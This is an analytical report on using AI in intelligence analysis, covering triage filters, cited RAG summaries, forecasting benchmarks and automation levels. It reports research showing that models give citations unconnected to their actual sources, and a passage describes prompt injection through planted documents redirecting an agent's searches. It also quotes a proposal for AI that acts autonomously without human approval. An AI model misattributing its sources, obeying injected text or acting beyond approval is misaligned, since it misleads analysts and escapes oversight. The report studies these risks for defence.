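*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest public match to the analyst's whole task. Teams had to search about a million news articles in each of four languages (Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian) and write a cited report in English. The best search entry merged the results of three search methods and then applied two ranking models in turn.

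### Where to set the filter

Triage applies the same test to everything that arrives. In one method Segal described for building a filter, a trained person marks a sample of documents as important or unimportant, and a model learns from the sample and then sorts a much larger pile. Such a model typically gives each message a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a message reaches a person.

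Suppose 100 of the analyst's million messages are relevant. Recall is the share of those 100 that the filter flags, and precision is the share of the flagged messages that are relevant. The false-positive rate is the share of the 999,900 irrelevant messages that the filter flags.

| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Relevant messages flagged | 95 | 80 |
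| Irrelevant messages flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | about 0.9% | about 7% |
| Relevant messages never seen | 5 | 20 |

Even the looser filter sounds good when a salesman describes it: it finds 95 per cent of what matters and wrongly flags only one irrelevant message in a hundred. But more than 99 of every 100 messages it flags are useless, because there are so many more irrelevant messages to make mistakes about:

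precision = (recall × relevant) / (recall × relevant + false-positive rate × irrelevant)

The same formula explains why a filter can seem to improve in a crisis. If 1,000 of the million messages mattered instead of 100, the stricter filter's precision would rise from 7 to 44 per cent with no change in the software.

At two minutes a message, one person would need about eight working weeks to read what the looser filter flags and less than one week for the stricter filter's output. The extra seven weeks or so would yield 15 more relevant messages, about one for every 600 read. That is well worth the time if one of the 15 reveals where the mines are, but absurd for a monthly note on port traffic. Setting the threshold means deciding how much a missed message matters, which is an analytic decision even when an engineer makes it or nobody changes the supplier's default.

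The filter's recall also affects what the analyst can write. If the filter drops one relevant message in five, "We have seen no reporting of a planned exercise" is weaker evidence that none is planned. The tradecraft standards require her to describe the quality of her data and methods, so she needs to know the filter's recall on this subject.

She may have trouble finding out. SCSP suggests that people could spot-check randomly selected inputs, which works well for false alarms because they are plentiful, but hardly works for misses. The stricter filter rejects nearly 999,000 messages, of which 20 are relevant, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.02 relevant messages on average. The checker would almost certainly find none and might conclude that the filter was excellent. It would be better to concentrate on messages just below the threshold, or to test the filter on messages already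 known to be relevant. The 20 misses will also tend to be the unusual relevant messages, such as those about the officer's cancelled holiday or the sailor's "barrel".

Adding a second filter can ease the trade-off between missing relevant messages and letting through irrelevant ones. Suppose a slower model rereads everything the looser filter flags, keeps 90 per cent of the relevant messages and throws out 95 per cent of the rest. That would leave about 85 relevant messages and 500 irrelevant ones, which is more relevant messages and fewer irrelevant ones than the stricter filter leaves. The numbers are invented, though, and two models with similar training may miss the same messages.

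Practitioners at SCSP's workshops had another objection to strict filters. They thought analysts gained expertise by triaging material, including marginally relevant items, and would know less about their subject if a filter passed on only the most relevant ones.

### Summaries and their citations

After the search and ranking, the language model receives the question and the top passages, which are usually numbered. It then writes a summary that cites the passages by number. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It reduces made-up claims and lets the analyst check the summary against the cited passages.

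A summary might read, "The navy has cancelled June leave in order to close the strait [3]." In passage 3, a real report, the dockyard clerk says that the navy has cancelled leave but gives no reason. Thakur and colleagues call this partial support. In the 2024 evaluation, human judges working from scratch examined 6,742 sentences, each with the first passage it cited, if any. They found full support for 2,752, partial support for 1,652 and none for 2,338, including sentences with no citation. The systems are now two years old, but the categories remain useful. Partial support is probably the hardest to spot because the passage does support part of the sentence.

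In many systems the model predicts the citation number just as it predicts the words, so the number doesn't record which passage the model used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model may cite a document that states this without having relied on it, or a document about Berlin's night-life that merely contains the right word. Researchers call this post-rationalisation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also notes that a citation can be correct even if the document had no influence on the sentence.

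An analyst will care how the model arrived at a claim if a source is later discredited. Until then, she might reasonably not care, as long as the claim is true and the cited document supports it. Suppose the clerk turns out to be a fraud, and she has to find every sentence that depended on him. If the model drew a claim from his report but cited a newspaper article with a similar claim, she will miss it when she searches for his report number.

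Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave a model a question and five passages and recorded its answer. Then they copied four words from that answer into a passage the model had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model first answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot of a Batman cartoon that never mentioned him, though the Ledger article was still among the five passages.

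The citation moved for 14 to 15 per cent of claims on two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, 9 per cent on a third and about 3 per cent on a set using other web pages. The rate without the copied words was zero by design, because Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the model had not cited. The model was small, with about 7 billion parameters, and larger models may move their citations less often. The test also measures only how often copied words can move a citation, so it doesn't show how often ordinary citations are wrong.

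Even perfect citations don't show what a summary left out. In the 2025 evaluation, no entry covered more than about 23 per cent of the facts the assessors wanted in a short report. That figure somewhat overstates the omissions, because a fact counted only if the sentence's citations also supported it, and reports were limited to 2,000 characters.

Lawrie and colleagues seem optimistic in concluding that citation accuracy is fast becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. In their results, the best entry had full support for 64 per cent of its sentences, under a strict rule that every citation must support the whole sentence. For another entry, an automatic checker approved 96 per cent of sentences, but the figure was 56 per cent under the assessors' judgements, about a third of which a language model filled in. An agency that relied on the automatic figure would greatly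 overestimate how reliable its citations were.

### Drafting, and why two runs differ

In the drafting step, the assistant writes the assessment from the summaries, the analyst's notes and the format instructions. Errors from earlier steps become part of its argument. "May get the minelayers" has become "commands the minelayers", and the assistant cites Orlo's appointment as evidence of a plan. Three summaries that all rest on the clerk can look like three sources. Losses also accumulate across the steps. If a relevant detail has an independent 95 per cent chance of surviving each of five steps, it has a 77 per cent chance of reaching the draft.

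Greater length seems to make reports less well supported. In the 2025 evaluation, reports of up to 10,000 characters covered more facts than short ones, but more of them had a low share of supported sentences, at least according to the automatic checker.

SCSP suggests that when nobody can explain how a system reached its output, agencies might treat the system as a source and judge it on its record, as they do with human sources. This is sensible up to a point, but a human source remains the same person, while a supplier can replace a model overnight and make its record out of date.

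The analyst may also ask for the same draft twice and get different answers. One cause is deliberate. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that designers put in from the kind that comes from the computing system. Designers let the model choose among likely words instead of always taking the top one, and they control the spread with a setting called temperature. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for word i and T is the temperature, then

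P(word i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that, when the temperature T is 1, a model has a 60 per cent chance of choosing "probably" as its next word and a 40 per cent chance of choosing "possibly". At T = 0.5, the chances become 69 and 31 per cent. As T approaches zero, the chance of "probably" should approach 100 per cent.

In practice, runs can differ even at zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A chip that handles several people's requests together may change the order depending on how many requests there are. According to a post quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer, this changing load is the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying answers.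 The post is credited to Horace He and appeared on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect in four models small enough to run on one chip. Word probabilities shifted noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and very little near 0 or 1, so the output is least stable where the model is most uncertain. A tiny shift can turn "probably" into "possibly", and since each word depends on the words before it, the rest of the paragraph may change too.

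Thinking Machines published code that keeps a model's calculations the same regardless of server load, so an agency that ran its own models could get repeatable answers, though they could still be wrong. The same question may also retrieve different passages next week, because the analyst's files change as new reports arrive. For a colleague to reconstruct her work, she would have to keep the question, the retrieved passages, the model's version and the output.

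### When an agent chooses the searches

An agent takes in a goal and produces a finished report. It writes a search, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it writes an answer instead of another search.

Searching in several steps can fix some of the faults of a single search. If the agent comes across Orlo's name, it can look him up in the personnel records. If a search for "mines" finds little and the agent sees "barrels" used oddly in two messages, it can search for that word too. A person might take days to do the same work.

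But the results of each search shape the next. The agent finds the clerk's report, searches for mines, finds more about mines and searches for ships that lay them. After 20 searches that return ten passages each, it has read at most 200 passages from a million messages, and nearly all of those passages are about a closure. It may never have searched for the navy's annual exercise, the main alternative in the analyst's key judgement. In that case, it will report that it found no sign of an exercise. The analyst could check every citation in the report and not discover the gap. To find it, she would need the list of searches, including those that returned nothing.

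There is little public evidence on whether agents write better reports with citations. A Johns Hopkins team entered ten "multiagent" runs in the 2025 evaluation. The best came close to the leading entries on the combined score for coverage and support, and one came near the bottom. Agents have improved a good deal since then, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

Khan and Bhuyan's test included three search agents that developers had trained from the same small model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse. Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' own searching to keep the comparison fair, so the test measured how the agents cite, not how well they search. The result suggests that developers who want honest citations will have to reward them directly.

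### Planted and deceptive material

A summary can match its source accurately and still be false. If Varenia plants a false story about an exercise, a good model will report the story accurately and cite it correctly. The model's only information about the source is what the passage contains, and the note on the source's reliability may be in another passage or file.

Repetition makes this worse. If ten news sites copy one planted story, a similarity search finds ten passages on the right subject. These may fill most of the shortlist and push out the single report that contradicts them. The assistant might then write that "multiple sources" describe an exercise. Software can group near-identical texts before ranking them, but rewritten versions are harder to detect, and the analyst still has to ask where each one got its information.

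An opponent could also word material like the questions analysts are likely to ask, so that searches rank it highly. Khan and Bhuyan's four copied words show that very little text may be enough to attract a citation, but they took the words from the model's own answer, which an opponent would have to guess. An opponent who had read the analysts' searches, as the intruders in the open-source system may have done, could guess more accurately.

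Some planted text may be aimed at the software itself. A language model receives the analyst's request and the retrieved documents as one long stretch of text, so a sentence in a document that reads like an instruction can affect what the model does. This is usually called prompt injection. An assistant would likely produce a slanted or incomplete summary as a result. With an agent, a planted sentence could also change the next search or the next file it opens, before anyone has looked at the results. Developers reduce the risk, but don't remove it, by training models to ignore such instructions and by marking documents off from requests. Agencies can also limit an agent's permissions. A misled agent will do less harm if it can only read the Varenian files than if it can also send messages or change records.

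## How good is AI at analytic work?

The best AI systems now do about as well as expert human forecasters on public forecasting questions about world events. There is much less evidence about the rest of an analyst's work. Researchers have tested AI on threat reports and open-source investigation, but often with private material or with quizzes that bear little resemblance to the job. No agency appears to have published a test of an AI assistant on classified reporting.

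### Threat reports and open-source investigation

Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies of language models in open-source intelligence and in cyber threat intelligence, the work of finding out who is attacking computer networks and how. That total overstates the amount of relevant research, because 14 of the studies concern unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and robotic surgery. The reviewers extracted full details from 48 studies and counted 37 of those as the core of the field.

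More than twenty of the studies list hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated on open-source intelligence material. That system, which retrieved documents before answering, had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent under conditions that Palmieri and colleagues call favourable and non-reproducible.

Whether 4 per cent is good depends on what is being counted. If one sentence in 25 were invented, a 50-sentence report would contain two inventions on average, and the chance of it containing none would be 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13 per cent. The analyst would be far better off if 4 per cent of reports contained an invention. The TREC evaluations of cited reports are still better evidence of how faithfully AI summarises, and even the best entry in them fell well short of full support.

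How well AI handles threat reports depends heavily on the test. The CyberMetric benchmark gave 25 language models and 30 human experts multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 91.25 per cent correctly, while the experts averaged 72.24 per cent. CyberThreat-Eval, a 2026 benchmark, instead followed the three stages of real threat analysts' work: triage of incoming material, a deeper search, and a written report. No model met analysts' standards for describing complex attackers or for report quality.

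Palmieri and colleagues conclude that the first result is an artifact of the benchmark's design. That is a little harsh, because knowing the field is part of the job. But an analyst who has to work out who broke into the Varenian dockyard's payroll system isn't given four answers to choose from, and the right answer may be that the evidence is inconclusive. The second result would be more informative if we knew how many junior analysts' drafts would meet the same standard of "acceptable to analysts". Models released since that test may also do better.

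The evidence is weaker still for AI agents. The agents in the survey use tools such as search engines for internet-connected devices and crawlers for the dark web, but their designers tested them only in benign conditions, mostly on private sets of tasks. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can poison a system's knowledge graph, its network of names and links, by feeding it false reports. None of the papers proposing a new system tested it against such an attack.

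The survey recommends that, for now, language models support collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and support to decision-makers. Researchers have studied those last three tasks the least, so the recommendation is based more on a lack of evidence than on evidence that the models fail at them.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting is easier to test than summarising because events eventually settle the matter. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

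Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose one analyst gives a 70 per cent chance that Varenia will close the Saren Strait by 30 June and a 20 per cent chance that its navy minister will resign by then. A colleague puts the chances at 95 and 40 per cent. Varenia closes the strait by the deadline, but the minister does not resign.

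| | Strait closes | Minister stays | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.065 |
| Colleague | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 | 0.081 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The colleague was nearly right about the strait but lost more on the minister. An analyst also gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes there is a 70 per cent chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she says 90 per cent instead, it worsens to 0.25, the same score she would get by saying 50 per cent.

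Nobody can compute an exact score for a key judgement that uses only the word "probably". If the event happens, the score could be anywhere from 0.20, if "probably" meant 55 per cent, to 0.04, if it meant 80 per cent. An agency that wants to compare its analysts with a machine needs a numerical probability from both.

Some results now use the Brier Index, a scale on which 50 per cent equals coin-flip guessing and 100 per cent is perfect foresight. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that the new scale does not change the rankings.

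### AI against expert forecasters

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs the most careful public comparison of AI and human forecasters. In the spring of 2026, 173 AI forecasting bots answered 297 questions on subjects from geopolitics to sport, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus selected the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. It then combined each group's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams.

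Metaculus uses its own head-to-head score instead of the Brier score. Zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest figures, published on 1 December:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
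| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. This doesn't prove that they are equal, because a comparison on around a hundred questions could miss a modest difference. In the spring, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a small lead for either side. The best individual people are still ahead of the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

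In the spring result, the Pros did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the totals were close. An office that produces many routine forecasts might still prefer the Pros, while one that mostly fears a large miss might also want the bots' forecasts.

Much of the bots' skill comes from the software around the model. Metaculus gave 65 bots of its own the same simple prompt, so they differed mainly in their underlying model. The best of these combined OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a news search, but for the first time none of them reached the top ten. The winner was GreeneiBot2, which its maker says runs several kinds of news and web research in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that by November general-purpose models were only about six months behind the specialised systems.

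The Metaculus Cup is a separate, seasonal contest open to people and machines. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, in a field of hundreds, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. In the spring Cup, people had taken the first two places and an AI the third.

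Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that a Cup season has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a good deal. The more AIs enter, the more likely it is that one of them gets lucky. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Cup win is impressive, but the comparison with the Pros is stronger evidence, and it puts the AIs and the Pros about level.

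ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. An AI system that matches superforecasters probably beats an ordinary analyst on the same kind of question, though this is an inference rather than a test result.

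The benchmark has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and takes "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that the outcomes are still unknown when the models answer, so no model can have learned them in training.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, and the institute acknowledges in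 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the statistical method used to compare those predictions with later AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the people in the 2024 round had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It also cited Metaculus's statement that the Pros led by a large margin in every contest, but the spring and summer results have since made that statement out of date.

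A more awkward objection is that the models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for each market question, and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) recomputed the scores as of 11 August for the 527 forecasters then on the benchmark. Of those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none, including the superforecasters' median, demonstrably beat it.

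### Public questions and secret ones

The clerk's report has no market price, which is one of several ways an intelligence question can be harder than the ones in these contests. Still, the two kinds of question overlap more than sceptics sometimes acknowledge. Start-ups already forecast events such as the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, and one of them, Mantic, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Analysts also use open sources, which AI can read much faster and across a much wider range than they can. For one Cup question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's documents.

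Bots do well when there is a lot to read, but the judgement on the Saren Strait rests on only one man and some pictures of a pier. Good Judgment complains that the benchmark's "market" questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas Good Judgment's clients ask about new situations with little data.

Deception changes the arithmetic as well. Suppose that, before the clerk reports, the chance of a closure is 20 per cent. An honest clerk would report mines on the pier 90 per cent of the time if the navy planned a closure and 10 per cent of the time if it didn't. His report makes the odds of a closure nine times higher, from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a probability of 69 per cent. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Varenian counterintelligence controls him and would have him report mines in either case. The report becomes much weaker evidence:

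P(report | closure) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93

P(report | no closure) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37

The odds rise by a factor of only 2.5, and the probability of a closure is about 39 per cent. Under the tradecraft standards, the closure is now "unlikely" rather than "likely", although the wording of the report has not changed. A forecaster who reads only public news seldom has to make this correction for a single source, so the contests provide little evidence about whether a bot would make it or would know where to get the 30 per cent.

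Policymakers also ask conditional questions, such as "If we send two frigates, will Varenia still close the strait?" Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, and were preparing a new test. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect the frigates would have. Governments tend to send frigates when a closure already looks likely, so a closure could follow without the frigates having caused it.

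Intelligence judgements are also harder to check than contest answers. Contest organisers choose questions that will have clear answers within months, but an agency may never learn whether Varenia meant to close the strait, particularly if the warning led the government to talk Varenia out of it.

The agencies could run a better test themselves. American intelligence has had a classified prediction market since 2010, and Britain has an unclassified forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar. An agency could give an AI system and a group of analysts the same reports on open questions, hide each side's forecasts from the other, and score both when the outcomes are known. It could add a few planted reports to see which side discounts them. Testing on old cases would be quicker but less reliable, because a model may have learned the outcomes of famous cases in training.

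### RAND's advice to the Air Force

An analyst can't tell from a tool's average score when to distrust it. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem for the US Department of the Air Force in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND. RAND uses "sense-making" to mean combining information from several kinds of intelligence, in this case to find and track targets. The study identified the main difficulties in the present process, assessed where AI could help, and examined the risks of a hypothetical AI system. It focused on how to adopt AI and did not compare the accuracy of machines and analysts.

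RAND's most useful advice is that analysts should learn to predict how a system will fail from what went into it. If developers train an image model on steel minelayers, an analyst can expect it to miss mines on a wooden fishing boat. She can do this without understanding the mathematics if she knows what was in the training data. Failures are much harder to predict this way for a commercial language model trained on a large part of the internet. RAND also stresses carefully built datasets with good metadata, the labels that record what each item is and where it came from.

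Warren and colleagues argue that older expert systems are still useful. An expert system applies rules that people have written down, for example to raise an alert when the navy cancels leave and moves mines in the same week. The system will miss a mine if a sailor calls it a barrel, but anyone can read the rule that produced an alert, and the same facts always produce the same alert.

Warren and colleagues advise the Air Force to begin with AI that fits existing ways of working, to prepare for more disruptive systems later. They want its organisations to agree on shared priorities and to assess the risks of each tool when they propose it. Because analysts are tired of new tools, they recommend choosing few and favouring those that need little training. They also want a plan to keep analysts from losing skills, which could include datasets for training them to recognise useful material themselves.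 Most of this advice concerns people and data, and newer models have not made it obsolete.

### Do structured techniques help people?

A fair test of AI compares it with human analysts, whose work intelligence agencies have spent decades trying to improve. The agencies' main method has been structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures intended to protect analysts from biases in their thinking. Richards Heuer, who wrote *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, promoted the best known of these, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and ranks the explanations by the result. This is meant to stop the analyst from settling on the first explanation that seems good enough.

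After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required common analytic standards. The 2007 version of the tradecraft directive called for analysts to use structured techniques routinely. Allied services also adopted these techniques, but few people tested whether they worked.

Tests since then have been discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami asked British intelligence analysts to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses. Some used ACH, while a control group was not told to use any technique. ACH did not improve the accuracy or consistency of the analysts' probabilities, and it sometimes made them worse. Several other studies found no benefit from ACH or some harm. A CIA training manual recommends group brainstorming, but research found that it reduced both the number and the quality of ideas.

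The dockyard case shows how ACH can go wrong. The simplest version of its table doesn't record how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another, or how likely each explanation was beforehand. Suppose the Varenian navy takes mines out of storage before 90 per cent of closures and 30 per cent of exercises. An analyst might mark the mines as consistent with both explanations and so give them no weight, although they triple the odds of a closure. She might also forget that exercises happen every year. If an exercise was nine times as likely as a closure, the mines raise the odds of a closure only to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent.

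Critics have two broader explanations. The first is that a bias usually has an opposite. Mandel and Barnes examined more than 2,000 Canadian intelligence forecasts and found that the analysts were significantly underconfident, so a technique that warned them against overconfidence would have made their forecasts less accurate. The second is noise, the random variation in how different people, or one person on different days, judge the same evidence. Breaking one judgement into thirty small ones creates thirty opportunities for noise, and instructions for ACH don't define "consistent" precisely.

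Simple arithmetic after the analysts had finished worked better. In the experiment with British analysts, correcting and combining their probabilities substantially improved accuracy. One correction makes the probabilities of rival explanations add up to 1. If an analyst gives 50 per cent to a closure, 20 to an exercise and 10 to a bluff, and these are the only possibilities, the total is 80, so dividing each by 0.8 gives 62.5, 25 and 12.5. Another, for underconfident forecasters, pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. A common formula is

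p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, a forecast of 70 per cent becomes about 84 per cent. The value of a has to come from the forecasters' past record, because the same formula would make an overconfident group's forecasts worse.

Defenders of structured techniques reply that accuracy on a short task was never the only purpose. A written table shows a manager which alternatives the analyst considered and which evidence she relied on, and it gives a dissenting colleague something specific to dispute. Routine training also lets an agency show Congress that it has a process, which mattered after the Iraq estimate. Defenders can also argue that brief training followed by an artificial problem may not reproduce what an experienced team does over several weeks. These points are reasonable, but the benefits they describe could be measured, and agencies have done little of that research.

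### Assistants that apply the techniques

An AI assistant can fill in an ACH table in seconds, and this would be a natural feature to add to the CIA's planned AI coworkers. It would save analysts time but wouldn't make the technique more accurate. A model might apply one definition of "consistent" more evenly than a tired analyst, and so reduce some of the noise. But if the same model proposes the explanations and fills in every cell, one misunderstanding can affect the whole table.

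Automation also weakens the defenders' argument. A table that an analyst fills in by hand is at least some evidence that she considered the alternatives. If an assistant fills it in after she has reached her conclusion, the table describes reasoning that nobody did, and a manager who relies on it will be misled.

A little structure may still help AI. Before giving a probability, Metaculus's house bots have to write down how much time is left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. The prompt also instructs them to put extra weight on the status quo, which is close to the base rate that a simple ACH table leaves out. Since all the house bots used the same prompt, the tournament can't show how much these steps contributed. An agency could find out by running one model on the same questions with the steps, without them, and with a full ACH table.

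The case for combining forecasts is stronger, and it seems to apply to both people and machines. In the spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten good bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots undid the gain, and Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. More evidence would support an assistant that collected separate probabilities from several analysts and models, corrected them and kept their scores than one that filled in tables. Analysts would have to state numerical probabilities, and agencies would have to keep records of who was wrong.

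## Which work stays with people, and why?

Officials often promise that people will make the final judgement when AI is used, but they seldom specify what a person does before reaching it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes the division of labour more exactly. It divides work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic.

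Engineers often rate the degree of automation on a ten-point scale. At level 4, the computer suggests one option. At level 5, it carries out that option only if a person approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. An official could describe all three levels as giving a person the final say, even though a level 6 system acts when the person is too busy to respond.

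### A leak inquiry

Suppose a newspaper prints two sentences from the classified assessment of the Saren Strait, which 212 employees had opened. The agency has software that looks for insider threats, meaning employees who may be leaking or stealing secrets. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) lists this among the uses of AI that defence, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies had adopted or were developing. It also reports that the FBI uses AI to help rank tips. In the invented inquiry, the work might divide like this:

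| Function | Software | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | records which files people open, copy and print | interviews staff |
| Analysing it | compares each person's activity with their usual pattern and ranks all 212 | looks for innocent explanations |
| Choosing | suggests whom to interview first | decides whether to open a case |
| Acting | can block someone's access to files | opens the case and requests phone records |

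The software ranks Ines Calder second because she opened 60 files on Varenia in one night, although she normally works on port statistics. She tells the investigator that she was covering for a sick colleague, and her manager confirms it. The log shows what she opened but not why, so the investigator, who had reached the choosing stage, has to go back to acquiring information. Real inquiries go through the four functions many times.

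The leaker opened the assessment once, as his job required, and photographed the screen with his phone. The software ranks him 140th. If the investigator interviews only the top ten, she will miss him, even though a person made every decision about opening a case. The investigator could guard against this by also using evidence from outside the log, such as who knows the reporter.

Parasuraman and colleagues decide how far to automate each function by looking first at the effects on human performance, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. By that test, the software could reasonably block Calder from copying files for an hour without anyone's approval, since the block is easy to reverse. Opening a case is different because it can damage her career even if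 the investigator later closes it.

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) credits this framework with shaping decades of research, but argues that designers should ask what the person and the machine ought to achieve together. It also describes Shneiderman's 2020 framework for human-centred AI, which holds that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. The leak inquiry supports Shneiderman. If the investigator could ask the software to re-rank the 212 people, putting those with links to the newspaper first, he would have more automation and more control than if he read the logs himself.

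### How much should an agency delegate?

*AI and expertise*, a September 2026 article by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, defines intelligence as "a delegation by decisionmakers of their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so she relies on intelligence officers to find out what was said.

If Martin is right, the policymaker never did most of the work that AI is taking over and has always depended on people she can't check, so it is hard to object to delegation itself. But an agency that uses an AI assistant delegates the work a second time. It still has to answer to the policymaker for the result, and she may want to know that AI was involved. The NGA provides roughly this information by labeling its machine-generated products.

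The most ambitious plan for delegation comes from three people with experience in the CIA's former Directorate of Digital Innovation. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, want to replace the usual sequence of collection, processing and analysis with teams of people and AI systems that do all of it at once. They expect three phases:

1. AI automates repetitive work, while officers oversee it and verify its output.
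2. AI becomes a collaborator that combines many kinds of data, and officers guide its hypotheses.
3. AI becomes a "strategic partner" that monitors world events and develops strategies, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics, leadership and final decisions.

They acknowledge that all this depends on substantial advances in AI. Some of it would also conflict with the tradecraft standards unless agencies took great care. In the second phase, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps". Suppose no satellite passes over the Varenian dockyard on Tuesday, and the software fills in where the minelayers probably were. Unless the software marks that position as an assumption, the analyst may mistake it for a sighting.

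In the third phase, the software also chooses and acts. Grunspan and colleagues write that it "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior". If the software exploits an opportunity on its own, nobody has approved that step, so it is hard to see how people would still make the final decisions, unless that means approving a general strategy in advance.

In *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, Russo (2026) objects that the plan blurs the line between analysing events and trying to change them. He points out that ODNI wants intelligence to inform decisions, not recommend policies, and that its directive forbids analysts from shaping their work for advocacy. He does not object to AI that helps analysts describe sources, clarify uncertainty or test assumptions.

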